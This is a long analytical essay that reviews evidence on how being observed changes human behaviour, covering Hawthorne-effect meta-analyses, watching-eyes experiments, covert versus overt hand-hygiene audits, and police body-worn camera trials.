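All five of the pooled trials in the 2014 review tested the effect of answering questions, usually on a form, and none put an observer in the room, so they don't show that the true effect of being watched is close to zero. The estimate of 1.21 for being observed or studied includes no randomized trials. The gap between the two estimates could reflect weaker methods in the second group, or an observer may affect people more than a questionnaire does. The reviews can't separate these explanations because the better-designed studies tested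 the milder kind of attention.

An average is also of limited use when the studies disagree this much. McCambridge and colleagues estimate that 93 percent of the variation between the 14 results is not due to chance. They conclude that there is no single Hawthorne effect and that the size of any effect probably depends on what people are doing. For example, obstetricians who knew their accuracy was being studied estimated babies' weights before birth no better than they had earlier (68.5 percent of estimates were close, compared with 67.9 percent), presumably because they were already trying to get it right.

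The effect can also be brief. When researchers sat in on consultations at outpatient clinics, patients' reports of the quality of care improved by 13 percent, then returned to the earlier level within 10 to 15 consultations. This looks like habituation. A study that lasted months might have missed the effect, even though a study of a few visits would have found it to be sizable.

Some people may not be able to change what researchers are measuring. Gongloor, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Utilization Unchanged in the Control Arm of a Randomized Clinical Trial*, followed 26 uninsured diabetes patients in Texas who received only their usual care during a trial. The patients used the clinic 11.9 times in the year before the trial and 11.4 times during it. The researchers suggest that cost, transport and inflexible jobs may have kept patients from acting on what they learned about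 their health. That is plausible, but a study of 26 people with no comparison group could easily have missed a modest effect.

### What people say about cameras

Many researchers now use a camera instead of an observer. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 studies with a total of 2,586 participants. In a pool of nine studies, 15 percent of participants said the camera had changed their behavior (interval 8 to 23 percent). In a pool of seven, 48 percent noticed the camera, but the interval was so wide (22 to 75 percent) that the average is a poor guide to any particular study. In a separate pool, 19 percent had concerns about being filmed.

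Herath and colleagues conclude that a camera may change the behavior of a small proportion of people, and that it may cause much less reactivity than a human observer. The second conclusion is weakly supported because they compare the 15 percent for cameras, which comes from what people said about themselves, with a figure of 42 percent from hand hygiene research that measured behavior. They warn readers to treat this comparison with caution.

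Self-report can't settle how much cameras change behavior, because a patient would have to know how the same conversation with the doctor would have gone without one. If they sat up a little straighter or complained a little less, they may not have noticed. Image concern can also affect their answers, since someone who was friendlier than usual to look good on film has a reason to say they are always like that.

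Even an honest and accurate answer doesn't show how much a person's behavior changed. Fifteen percent of people might have glanced at the lens once, or hidden what the researchers most wanted to see. The figures also include only people who agreed to be filmed, and those who refused may have been the most likely to react.

Self-reports don't always err in the same direction. Two of the studies measured both awareness of the camera and changes in behavior. In one, 80 percent of participants who noticed the camera said they had changed their behavior. In the other, researchers coded behavior from the recordings, and the figure was 9.8 percent. The studies differed in other ways, and coders would have noticed a patient waving at the camera more easily than one choosing their words.

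Herath and colleagues count only six studies that used objective measures, though they describe seven. Cameras seemed to change how long doctors took over a colonoscopy and how people performed on a visual search task. Two studies of hand hygiene had conflicting results. The reviewers report no change in the other three, which covered blinking, putting on protective equipment, and behavior directed at the camera. They appear to have misclassified the blinking study, since its title includes the words "awareness that one's blinks are being counted alters blink behavior."

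If the blinking study should be reclassified, four of the seven studies with objective measures found a change. Herath and colleagues counted only five such findings among all 28 studies. Seven studies are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference gives some reason to think that self-reports understate the effect.

The evidence that people get used to cameras has the same weakness. Six studies reported that more time on camera made participants more comfortable or less reactive, but all six relied on surveys or comments, such as participants saying they had forgotten the camera was there. They may well have forgotten it, but a person can stop thinking about a camera and still keep up the behavior they adopted when it was new.

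### Pictures of watching eyes

Experiments with pictures of eyes test whether people react even when nothing can watch them. Haley and Fessler ran an early example, using a drawing of eyes in a dictator game. Bateson, Nettle and Roberts (2006), in *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting*, then tested the idea in their department's coffee room at Newcastle University, where 48 people could pay for drinks through an honesty box.

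For ten weeks, the researchers alternated the banner at the top of the price list above the counter between a pair of eyes and a picture of flowers. Because they couldn't see who drank what, they divided each week's takings by the amount of milk used. Takings averaged 42 pence per liter of milk with the eyes and 15 pence with the flowers, or 2.76 times as much with the eyes. Even the higher figure was less than the 50-pence price of one coffee, so people probably didn't pay for most drinks under either picture.

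In *Bateson et al.’s (2006) Cues-of-Being-Watched Paradigm Revisited*, Carbon and Hesslinger (2011) pointed out that the order of the pictures was not random. Anything else in the department that followed a two-week cycle could have produced the same alternating pattern. The data are also only ten weekly totals, so nobody knows whether many people paid a little more or a few people paid a lot more.

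They also disputed the statistics. Bateson and colleagues had reported a p-value of 0.011, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about once in ninety tries if the pictures had no effect. When Carbon and Hesslinger corrected for unequal variation in the data, the p-value rose to 0.054, just above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. But one of their alternative tests still gave a significant result, and its score implies that people paid more in the eye week in 24 of the 25 possible pairings of an eye week with a flower week. The pattern was therefore fairly consistent, though all the data came from one kitchen.

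Carbon and Hesslinger then gave 138 students a questionnaire decorated with either eyes or flowers. It asked, for example, whether they would lend their notes to a student who had been absent. The pictures made no difference to the answers. This is weak evidence against the original finding, because students could say they would lend their notes without having to do it, and they already knew that a researcher would read their answers.

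Two meta-analyses posed a larger challenge in 2017, when neither found a significant effect of artificial eyes on generosity. Stefanie Northover, who carried them out with Pedersen, Cohen and Andrews, describes them in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. One covered how much people gave, in 26 experiments with 2,732 participants. The other covered whether they gave anything, in 27 experiments with 19,512 participants.

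Earlier studies had often found an effect only under certain conditions, but those conditions differed from study to study. In one study, eyes affected men but not women. In another, they had an effect only when few people were around, and in a third, only when many were. Northover did not test these conditions, but she was right to find the pattern worrying, because researchers who divide their data in enough ways will usually find a group that seems to respond.

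In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) defends the coffee room study, which he co-wrote. He argues that pictures of eyes can matter when the task is real, people don't know they are in an experiment, few onlookers are present and few people behave well to begin with. He says the 2017 meta-analysis left out studies of this kind. In a laboratory game, participants already know that the experimenter is watching, so a picture adds little. Nettle also cites positive results from other groups, including a study of charitable giving in a Japanese tavern.

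Nettle's argument is a fair answer to anyone who cites laboratory games as a failed replication of the honesty box, but it is a weaker defense of the effect itself. Although he wrote that he knew of no failed replication under his conditions, some field experiments had come close to being one. *Stylized and Photographic Eye Images Do Not Increase Charitable Donations* (Lennon, Grant and Montrose, 2017) reports a field experiment that found no benefit. *No Support for the Watching Eyes Effect* reports three more, in which researchers dropped 540 letters in 13 Dutch neighborhoods and counted how many came back. Stylized eyes on the envelope made no significant difference to the return rate. The people who found the letters had no reason to think they were in an experiment, and many were probably alone when they decided whether to post one.

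Laboratory results have also remained disappointing. In *No effect of 'watching eyes'*, Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce both the basic effect and an earlier finding that less generous people respond more strongly to observation, but found that the eyes had no effect.

Images of eyes may affect bad behavior more than generosity. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that eye images reduced the risk of antisocial behavior by 35 percent. They note that reviews of security cameras found that they reduced crime by only 16 percent. It would be surprising if a photograph deterred people better than a working camera, and the camera figure covers only crime, while the eye figure covers a wider range of misconduct. Still, the 35 percent reduction is the best result in the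 watching eyes literature, and it fits Nettle's point that a picture can reduce bad behavior only where there is some to begin with.

The widest review, by Wang, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), found a much smaller average effect. *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* collected 216 results from 91 articles on generosity, dishonesty, moral judgment and other outcomes, and found a small but significant effect, equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.26. In Haley and Fessler's game, an effect of that size would raise the share of givers from 55 percent to about 61, whereas Haley and Fessler found a rise to 88. The effect did not differ significantly by type of behavior or type of experiment, which is some evidence against the idea that eye cues work mainly in the field or mainly on bad behavior.

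A small average effect is believable, although selective reporting could also produce one. Either way, these experiments can't show how people respond to real observers. A person may ignore photocopied eyes because they know the eyes can't see them.

### Workers who hide their use of AI advice

A field experiment used a real evaluator, a human resources specialist with some say over who would be rehired, and changed only one thing that she could see. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as bear, bottle and truck. The workers chose a category, then saw an AI system's recommendation and could switch if it differed from their choice. Almog told them the AI was right 85 percent of the time.

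The job paid $10. Workers also knew that 30 percent of them would be offered $20 to do it again, and that the specialist's scores would guide the choice. Almog told some workers, chosen at random, that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, and told others that she would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told everyone that the specialist had instructions to judge how accurate they would be if they did the same AI-assisted task again.

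Workers switched to the AI's answer 30.5 percent of the time when their use of the AI was private and 26.2 percent of the time when the specialist could see it, a relative drop of 14 percent. Their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent because they turned down good advice, even though they were supposed to be judged on accuracy. When observed, they spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and they did not get better at telling when the AI was right.

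Almog's model explains how this could be a sensible choice for the worker. Let *p* be the worker's confidence in their own answer and *κ* the probability that the AI is right. If nobody sees the switching, the best rule is to switch whenever *p* is below *κ*. If the worker expects to lose credit for switching, the rule becomes:

switch if *p* ≤ *κ* − *λ*

Here *λ* is the expected penalty for one extra switch, measured in correct answers. When the worker's confidence in their own answer is between *κ* − *λ* and *κ*, they keep it even though they think the AI's answer is more likely to be right.

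Another part of the experiment gives a rough estimate of *λ*. Almog rehired some of the workers to rate other workers' results, with a bonus that depended on how accurate a highly rated partner was. The raters still marked people down for using the AI. Three extra switches lowered a rating slightly more than one wrong answer did, which makes *λ* about a third. If workers expected the same penalty from the specialist, and *κ* is 0.85, they would switch only when they were less than about 52 percent sure of their own answer. They would keep an answer they were 60 percent sure of, even though the AI's was more likely to be right.

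This is a clean test of image concern in several respects. The specialist evaluated both groups and saw their accuracy, and the groups differed only in whether she could also see how much they relied on the AI. The workers thought they were doing an ordinary job, so they had no reason to guess at a researcher's hypothesis. Both groups also had the same supervision and feedback, whereas changes in these make the Hawthorne records hard to interpret. However, the design doesn't separate a wish to look competent from a wish to be rehired, because a worker who made a worse impression could lose the second job.

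Workers in a third group learned that the specialist knew they all had strong records on the platform, but even with this reassurance they used the AI less than the private group did. Almog concludes that workers were afraid of seeming to lack confidence in their own judgment. His evidence comes from letting workers choose a trait to highlight in their public feedback. The share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled when the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more than average.

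That exercise is less convincing than the main result. Almog had just reminded those workers that heavy use of AI might worry future employers, and that the sentence they chose could help address the concern. This comes close to a demand characteristic. The reminder can't explain the drop in switching, because it came after the image task.

Almog reports a companion experiment on another platform, Prolific, in which participants did the same task but none of their earnings depended on what an observer thought of them. They still followed the AI less when somebody could see them do it, which lowered their chances of a bonus for accuracy.

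## Hidden observers and sensors compared with visible observers

The pooled trials don't settle how much people change when somebody walks in to watch. The most direct way to find out is to keep a record that people don't notice, or have stopped thinking about, and see how it changes when a visible observer arrives. The difference estimates reactivity to that observer.

The hidden record can come from a sensor or from a covert observer, who takes notes without the others knowing. The same sensor counts both with and without a visible observer present, so its errors largely cancel out in the comparison. When a covert observer is used, one person usually counts openly and another secretly. If the open observer is stricter than the covert one, the results will differ even when nobody's behavior has changed.

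Most of this research concerns hand hygiene in hospitals (washing with soap or, more often, rubbing with alcohol). The World Health Organization (WHO) lists five moments when staff should clean their hands: before touching a patient, before a clean or sterile procedure, after contact with body fluids, after touching a patient, and after touching the patient's surroundings. Compliance is the percentage of those moments at which they do. Many hospitals send auditors to the wards to measure it, so staff know the rule and are used to being observed.

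### Dispensers that record every use

In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014) used a system that logged every press of the soap and hand-rub dispensers on two transplant wards for eight months. The hospital's auditors wore electronic tags so the researchers could work out which dispensers were in an auditor's view. Neither the auditors nor the staff knew the aim of the study. Dispensers in an auditor's view were each used 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of view at the same time.

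That comparison alone could mislead, because auditors may go where there is most activity. The researchers therefore also looked at the same dispensers in an earlier week, when the rate was 1.07, and in the few minutes before the auditor arrived, when it was 1.50. The second figure is the most persuasive, because the dispensers would already have been busy if auditors had simply followed the activity. Depending on the comparison, staff used the dispensers 2.5 to 3.5 times as often with an auditor in view.

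The increase occurred in the hallways. Use inside patient rooms did not change significantly, which suggests that staff were reacting to an auditor they could see, not becoming more careful in general. Michael Gardam, one of the researchers, said in a press release quoted by the blog Avian Flu Diary (2014) that the size of the effect "calls into question the accuracy" of hospitals' observed rates.

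In *Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance Through Comparing Direct Observation*, Hagel, Reischke and colleagues (2015) counted how often staff in an intensive care unit in Jena, Germany, used hand hygiene dispensers and how often they should have cleaned their hands, which dispenser counts alone don't show. A medical student stayed in a four-bed room for two hours at a time and told the nurses she was there to observe hand hygiene. Electronic dispensers recorded every use during her visit and the other six hours of the shift. Over 48 shifts, staff used the dispensers 21 times an hour when she was there and 8 times an hour when she wasn't.

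The student recorded 51 percent compliance with hand hygiene. She counted about 11 occasions per patient per hour when staff needed to clean their hands. Outside her visits, they did so about twice per patient per hour, so Hagel and colleagues concluded that unobserved compliance was below 20 percent. They assumed that the room was equally busy throughout the shift, which they couldn't check. But the student chose her visiting times at random, so workload is unlikely to explain a nearly threefold difference.

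More than 95 percent of the dispenser uses she counted came when the WHO rules required hand cleaning, so staff apparently did not use the dispensers for show. They knew when to clean their hands but mostly did not do so in the other six hours.

*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* shows why it matters to measure observed and unobserved conduct with the same instrument. In two intensive care rooms in São Paulo, human observers recorded 64.7 percent compliance, while an electronic system recorded 70.6 percent during the same sessions. With no human observer present, the electronic system recorded 40.3 percent. The system's two figures differ by about 30 points, but the gap is 24 points if the human observers' figure is used for the observed sessions. Some of the gap may reflect different routines at night, because the unobserved figure covers all 24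 hours.

### How quickly the effect fades after a visit

Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, measured the use of hand antiseptic dispensers in another German intensive care unit during and after an observer's visits. A trained student made ten visits between 6:30 and 9:00 a.m., and staff knew the time and place of each visit. Dispenser use averaged 3.9 per patient per hour during the visits, compared with 2.6 in the same rooms at the same time on other days. Use returned to its usual level as soon as a visit ended.

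Rahe and colleagues estimate that the 70 percent compliance the student recorded should be reduced by 24 percent, to about 53 percent. But the rates they report imply a reduction of a third, which would put unwatched compliance nearer 47 percent.

The abrupt return to normal is evidence against heightened self-awareness as the main mechanism, since some of that effect should have outlasted the visit. The identity of the observer also seemed to matter. A well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80 to 85 percent compliance in the same unit over the years, while the student recorded 70 percent. Staff may have had more to fear from the specialist or cared more about the specialist's opinion, although the two observers may also have counted differently.

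*Out of sight, out of mind*, by Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, measured how far the effect spread across two transplant wards in Toronto. Auditors made open one-hour visits at random locations. In the room nearest the auditor, staff used the dispensers 9.86 times an hour, compared with 3.98 without an auditor. The increase was smaller farther away and did not last beyond the first hour after the auditor left. The decline looks slower than in the German unit, but the difference may come from how the researchers grouped the data. The increase also appeared in the part of an hour before the visit began, which suggests that their time blocks did not cleanly separate the visit from the time around it.

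### Covert observers

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, used human observers instead of sensors, which let them record who was cleaning their hands. In a large hospital in Taiwan, 38 staff members, mostly nurses, observed openly, while 93 other observers, mostly medical students, watched secretly during their normal duties. The students memorized short codes, such as 14R for a doctor who used hand rub between two patients, and wrote them down afterward. Both groups had nearly identical training and passed the same tests.

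The researchers then matched 3,047 overt observations with covert ones from the same occupation, department, location and time of day. Compliance was 78 percent under overt observation and 55 percent under covert observation. The matched odds ratio was 3.2, much larger than the overall estimates in the pooled reviews.

| Group or place | Overt observation | Covert observation | Difference in points |
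|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 84.2% | 54.2% | 30.0 |
| Physicians | 67.9% | 57.4% | 10.5 |
| Outpatient clinics | 64.7% | 24.1% | 40.6 |
| Wards | 78.1% | 50.3% | 27.8 |
| Intensive care | 80.6% | 69.2% | 11.4 |

Nurses complied much more often than physicians under overt observation, but the two groups had about the same compliance under covert observation. Overt observation had therefore changed the gap between the groups as well as the level of compliance. The hospital had trained the students because it had found that doctors had the lowest compliance of any group, so it may have been trying to correct a difference that its audits had largely created.

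The choice of observers could explain some of the difference between nurses and physicians. Most overt observers were nurses, and nurses may care more than physicians do about another nurse's opinion. Physicians may also have set a good example for medical students without suspecting that the students were covert observers. In that case, the covert figure for physicians would be too high, and their reactivity would look smaller than it was. But Wu and colleagues cite a study by Kovacs-Litman and colleagues that found a similar pattern, with a gap between overt and covert observation of 41 points for nurses and 19 for physicians.

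*The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care* (Purssell, Drey and colleagues, 2020) reviewed nine studies that compared routine overt audits with a covert observer, sensor or security camera over the same period. The estimated effect ranged from −6.9 percent, in a small sample, to 65.3 percent, and the reviewers did not combine the results into a single figure. In the two studies that measured the effect's duration, it was brief.

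None of the studies fully described how its researchers checked the accuracy of the hidden record. In one, covert auditors had only a day of training and a day of supervised practice. Purssell and colleagues still find clear evidence of an effect on general wards, which seems right because the effect was large in most of the studies.

They also note smaller effects in intensive care (4.2 percent) and transplant units (16.4 percent), and suggest that staff in high-risk units are more careful anyway. The transplant evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. It comes from the Toronto wards, where staff cleaned their hands at only about 40 percent of the required moments when unobserved and about 80 percent with auditors present, according to UHN Research's *Keeping an Eye on Hand Hygiene*. The 16.4 percent may be low because it averages rooms near the auditor with rooms farther away.

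### Why an Iranian hospital found no difference

Zand, Sanaei and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence*, found no sign of reactivity in nine intensive care units at a hospital in Shiraz. Compliance was 58.4 percent in 776 overt observations and 60.3 percent in 1,780 covert ones. If the observations were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 6 points higher under covert observation to 2 points higher under overt observation, which excludes an effect as large as the one in Taiwan.

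Zand and colleagues suggest that intensive care staff have more training, follow the example of senior physicians and are used to frequent audits. Wu and colleagues also found a smaller effect in intensive care. But the studies in Jena and São Paulo found large effects in intensive care, so the setting alone does not explain a complete absence of the effect.

They also suggest that staff noticed the covert observers, since unfamiliar people stand out in such a unit. But these observers were nurses from the same units, working their normal shifts. Their colleagues could still have heard about the audit, in which case both groups of staff would have known they were being observed.

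The overt and covert observations also differed in who was observed and when. Nurses made up 74 percent of those observed overtly and 49 percent of those observed covertly, and overt observers worked only during the day. Neither difference seems to explain the result. Among nurses alone, compliance was 62.4 percent under overt observation and 64.1 percent under covert observation. Compliance under covert observation was almost the same by day and by night.

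More likely, the two groups of observers counted differently. The overt observers were infection control staff who did nothing else during their 20- to 30-minute sessions, while the covert observers had patients to look after and were judging their own coworkers. The covert observers may have been more lenient, or may have better remembered the times a colleague cleaned their hands than the times they didn't. For hand hygiene after touching a patient's surroundings, overt observers recorded 22 percent compliance and covert observers 47 percent. It seems unlikely that an inspector's presence would halve compliance, so the two groups probably applied the rule differently.

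Zand and colleagues conclude that both methods are suitable. Their data can't support that conclusion, because lenient counting by the covert observers could have hidden an effect of observation. A sensor recording during both overt and covert sessions would have shown whether it did.

### Tanzanian clinicians

Leonard and Masatu (2006), in *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, used patients' memories to measure care that no researcher had watched. Their team sat in on consultations in the Arusha region of Tanzania and interviewed patients about their care, including some who had seen the clinician before the team arrived. This is the outpatient study in McCambridge and colleagues' review. Reported quality rose by 13 percentage points, and the gain wore off within 10 to 15 consultations.

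Clinicians' tiredness doesn't explain the decline well, because patients' reports were steady before the visit, when clinicians were also seeing one patient after another. Patients may have given kinder answers once researchers were around, which could explain the rise but not why the effect wore off a dozen patients later.

The decline happened while the team was still there, so this is habituation, unlike the drop after an auditor leaves a ward. Healthcare Economist's *Using the Hawthorne Effect to explain patient satisfaction and quality* (2008) describes how Leonard later used the temporary improvement to study whether patients notice better care. This is hard to study when care improves gradually, because patients' expectations may rise at the same pace. An observer's arrival raises quality suddenly, before expectations can adjust.

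Leonard and Masatu (2010), in *Using the Hawthorne effect to examine the gap*, treat a doctor's performance under observation as a measure of their best possible practice, and subtract their ordinary performance from it. They can do this because a doctor who becomes more thorough as soon as a colleague sits down must already have known how. The difference is care that the doctor was able to give but didn't. More training won't close that gap, although better motivation might. Leonard and Masatu found that some employers got their doctors to work close to their best.

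The gap could be important in Tanzania, where the average doctor carries out only half of the steps that national protocols require, according to the Maryland Population Research Center's *Measuring the Link between Medical Effort and Patient Outcomes*. But the method depends on observed doctors doing everything they can. If some hold back, or an observer makes them nervous, it underestimates their ability. It could also overestimate what doctors can keep up, since a doctor may be able to examine ten patients a day thoroughly but not forty.

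An observer outside the consulting room seems to have less influence. *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews* compared days when researchers questioned patients on their way out of Tanzanian clinics with days when they didn't. On interview days, prescribing of malaria drugs without a reported test result was an estimated 27 percent lower, a difference just short of statistical significance. The study found only modest signs of better practice, and they varied over time. Clinics also recorded about two more consultations on interview days, so some of the apparent change may have been in record-keeping.

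### Soap and stoves at home

Two studies applied the sensor design in homes instead of hospitals. In Bangladesh, Ram and colleagues (2010) gave families bars of soap with motion sensors inside, and an observer later visited to watch them wash their hands. The soap moved more during the visit than at the same time of day beforehand. In Uganda, Simons and colleagues (2017) attached temperature loggers to cooking stoves. While researchers visited to take measurements, families used their new fuel-efficient stoves more and their traditional open fires less. They went back to their old habits when the visits stopped.

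The Ugandan families had less reason to fear punishment than a nurse under audit. Image concern, demand characteristics, or both could explain their behavior, since researchers who come to measure a new stove obviously hope that people are using it. The same explanations could apply to the soap study. In both studies, a researcher who relied only on the visits would have overestimated how much the household had adopted the healthier habit.

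### When the change is large

The hospital studies use different measures, so the figures below are comparable only within each row.

| Study | Measure | Visible observer | No visible observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srigley and colleagues | Uses per dispenser per hour | 3.75 | 1.48 |
| Hagel and colleagues | Uses per four-bed room per hour | 21 | 8 |
| Vaisman and colleagues | Uses per hour in the nearest room | 9.86 | 3.98 |
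| Rahe and colleagues | Uses per patient per hour | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | Compliance | 78% | 55% |
| Zand and colleagues | Compliance | 58.4% | 60.3% |

The large effects involve behavior with a clear and familiar norm. Hospital staff know that they should clean their hands, and nearly all the hand cleaning in Jena came at the right moments. An observer can't produce that kind of improvement in people who don't know what the observer wants to see.

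Hand cleaning is also easy to change, because pressing a dispenser takes a second or two and the dispenser is often within reach. By contrast, the obstetricians in McCambridge and colleagues' review couldn't estimate a baby's weight more accurately just because someone was checking. Still, observation evidently does not remove every obstacle to following a rule. Even with the student watching in Jena, staff cleaned their hands before only 25 percent of clean or sterile procedures, but after 73 percent of patient contacts.

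*Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* likewise lists ease of compliance as a factor, along with frequent opportunities and low initial compliance. The evidence for low initial compliance is mixed. The results from the Taiwanese hospital fit, since the effect was largest in outpatient clinics and smallest in intensive care. But Hagel and colleagues cite a study by Kohli and colleagues in which observation raised compliance from 79 to 98 percent in high-performing units and only from 40 to 47 percent in low-performing ones. Perhaps being watched makes staff who are proud of their record try harder but doesn't matter to staff who rarely comply.

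People also react more to an observer they can see. The effect was strongest in the hallway or room where the auditor stood, and exit interviewers outside the consulting room had much less influence than observers inside it. In *Who Is in the Room?*, De Masi, Manzano and colleagues (2026) cite the 3.75 and 1.48 figures to argue that AI models trained on recordings of pediatric emergencies may "encode performance rather than practice." The concern is reasonable, but those figures measure the reaction to an auditor in a hallway, and staff may react much less to a fixed camera they pass every day.

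Short visits make the effect look larger because they end before people get used to the observer. Auditors also see very little of the work. *Hand hygiene compliance rates* reports that human auditors observed an average of 255 opportunities per quarter, while an automated system recorded 147,308. On the surgical ward, the auditors' compliance rates were more than 30 percentage points too high.

Hagel and colleagues warn against applying a fixed correction, such as dividing every observed rate by three. In the Taiwanese results, for example, visible observers recorded 81 percent in intensive care. Dividing that by three would give 27 percent, but covert observers recorded 69 percent.

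### What hidden records miss

Sensors count acts but usually can't measure how well they are done. A dispenser records the same event whether the user scrubs every finger or wipes one palm, and whether the user is a nurse or a visitor. A motion sensor can't distinguish washing with soap from moving the soap out of the way. None of the nine studies in Purssell and colleagues' review assessed how well people cleaned their hands. Staff may clean their hands more thoroughly when watched, in which case a count of uses understates the change, or they may clean them more often but more hastily.

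Rahe and colleagues came closest to measuring quality, because their dispensers recorded the amount of hand rub. Staff took 2.91 milliliters per use under observation and 2.81 otherwise, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both amounts are close to the 3 milliliters that Rahe and colleagues give as the WHO recommendation, so there was little room for improvement. Staff did not take smaller doses to save time, but these measurements can't show whether they rubbed for long enough.

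The unwatched condition in Jena may not have been entirely unwatched, because staff knew that the dispensers were monitoring hand hygiene. The study can't establish Hagel and colleagues' claim that such systems avoid the Hawthorne effect, since the dispensers were recording in both conditions. If staff cleaned their hands a little more because of the dispensers, true unwatched compliance was even lower than the estimate. This effect was probably limited because the dispensers could not identify individuals. Permanent electronic monitoring of named employees might be harder to ignore.

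Covert observers can judge hand-cleaning technique, but they have to stay hidden. Purssell and colleagues note that the WHO does not recommend covert audits, because staff who discover one may become mistrustful and resentful. Discovery would also distort later measurements, because nurses who know that any student on the ward might be counting have a reason to clean their hands whenever a student is present.

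## Trials of police body-worn cameras

A body-worn camera is a small video and sound recorder that a police officer clips to a uniform or a pair of glasses. British forces began trying them in the 2000s. American departments bought them in large numbers after the deaths of Michael Brown in 2014 and Freddie Gray in 2015 led to protests against police violence.

The rollout of body-worn cameras produced what are probably the largest randomized tests of recording in ordinary life. Departments that were already issuing cameras could randomly choose which officers got them first, at little extra cost. They also counted uses of force, complaints and arrests for every officer, with or without a camera, so researchers had a record of the unfilmed group. But officers write much of this record themselves, a weakness that data from a soap dispenser sensor don't have.

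### Why a camera might restrain both sides

The usual theory is that cameras make people more self-aware and more afraid of punishment, so officers and suspects who know they are being recorded should be more reluctant to hit each other. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) point out in their Campbell Collaboration review, *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, that this makes the results hard to interpret. If police use less force, officers may be holding back, or suspects may be giving them less cause to use it.

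Cameras could also have less welcome effects. Officers often let minor offenders off with a warning, and Lum and colleagues suggest that a filmed officer may enforce the law strictly instead, for fear of seeming unfair. Some officers may avoid optional work, such as stopping cars, because it gives other people more to criticize. Researchers call this de-policing. Many officers like the cameras because they expect the footage to protect them from false complaints, so they have less reason to fear being filmed.

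### Rialto

*The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) reports the first randomized trial of the cameras, in Rialto, California, a city of about 100,000 people. The department had only 54 frontline officers, too few to split into two useful groups, so the researchers randomized shifts instead. Over a year from February 2012, they assigned cameras to about half of 988 shifts. On those shifts, officers had to film nearly every encounter and tell people they were being filmed.

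Officers used force in 8 incidents during camera shifts and 17 during the others. The popular claim that cameras halve the use of force comes from these numbers. But 25 incidents are very few, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.91 to 4.78, which includes 1, the value for no difference. A different calculation, based on rates per 1,000 encounters, gave a statistically significant result. The researchers corrected a results table in 2019 and said their findings still held.

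The trial's other famous result, a fall of almost 90 percent in complaints, is weaker because it compares the whole department before and during the trial, not shifts randomly assigned to have cameras or go without. The department received 24 complaints in the year before the trial and 3 during it, and 2 of those 3 came from shifts with cameras.

Officers used force less often even on shifts without cameras. The department had recorded about 60 uses of force in the year before the trial, or roughly 30 for each half of its shifts. During the trial, officers used force 17 times on the half without cameras. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland think officers carried their new habits from one shift to the next, which is plausible because the same officers worked both kinds of shift. However, the police chief was running the experiment, and his interest may have made officers more careful with or without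 a camera.

### Larger trials

*Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (2016) combined ten trials with the same design, including Rialto's. They covered 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts in eight British and American police forces, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programs. On average, cameras had no effect on the use of force. The standardized difference was 0.02 (interval −0.09 to 0.13), and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.

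The rate of assaults on officers per 1,000 arrests was 14 percent higher in shifts with cameras. One explanation from the researchers, as Lum and colleagues describe it, is that filmed officers become so self-conscious that they lose control of the situation. Some of the increase may also come from the measure itself, because if officers with cameras make fewer arrests, assaults per arrest will rise even when the number of assaults stays the same. Lum and colleagues' pooled estimate is that cameras reduce arrests by about 4 percent, which would account for only a small part of the 14 percent increase. The data also depend on officers reporting assaults themselves, and those with footage may be more willing to do so.

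Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, randomized officers instead of shifts, so no officer was supposed to alternate between wearing a camera and going without. In Washington, DC, they assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without, and measured outcomes over seven months in each police district. The table shows yearly rates per 1,000 officers, using figures from their longer report, *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (2017). The intervals are calculated from the standard errors.

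| Outcome | Without cameras | Difference with cameras | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of force | 807 | +74 | −97 to +244 |
| Complaints | 280 | +57 | −24 to +138 |
| Arrests for disorderly conduct | 1,417 | −128 | −671 to +416 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Yokum and colleagues call the effects very small, which is slightly misleading, since their best estimates are a 9 percent increase in force and a 20 percent increase in complaints. The trial is more useful for ruling out large benefits. The intervals exclude a fall of more than about 12 percent in force or 9 percent in complaints, at least when officers with cameras are compared with colleagues without them.

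### What the reviews find

Lum and colleagues pooled 30 studies, some randomized and some not. Their estimates compare officers with and without cameras.

| Outcome | Change with cameras | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints against officers | −16.6% | −30.0% to −0.7% |
| Use of force | −6.8% | −19.5% to +7.9% |
| Arrests | −3.9% | −12.7% to +5.8% |
| Activity that officers initiate | +3.8% | −5.2% to +13.5% |
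| Calls that send officers to a scene | +2.6% | −3.0% to +8.6% |
| Assaults on officers or resistance | +15.9% | −4.9% to +41.3% |

The estimate for force comes from 26 studies, according to CrimeSolutions. It is consistent with either a modest reduction or none, and with the Washington result. These figures also give little support to fears of de-policing, since officers with cameras initiated slightly more activity, if anything.

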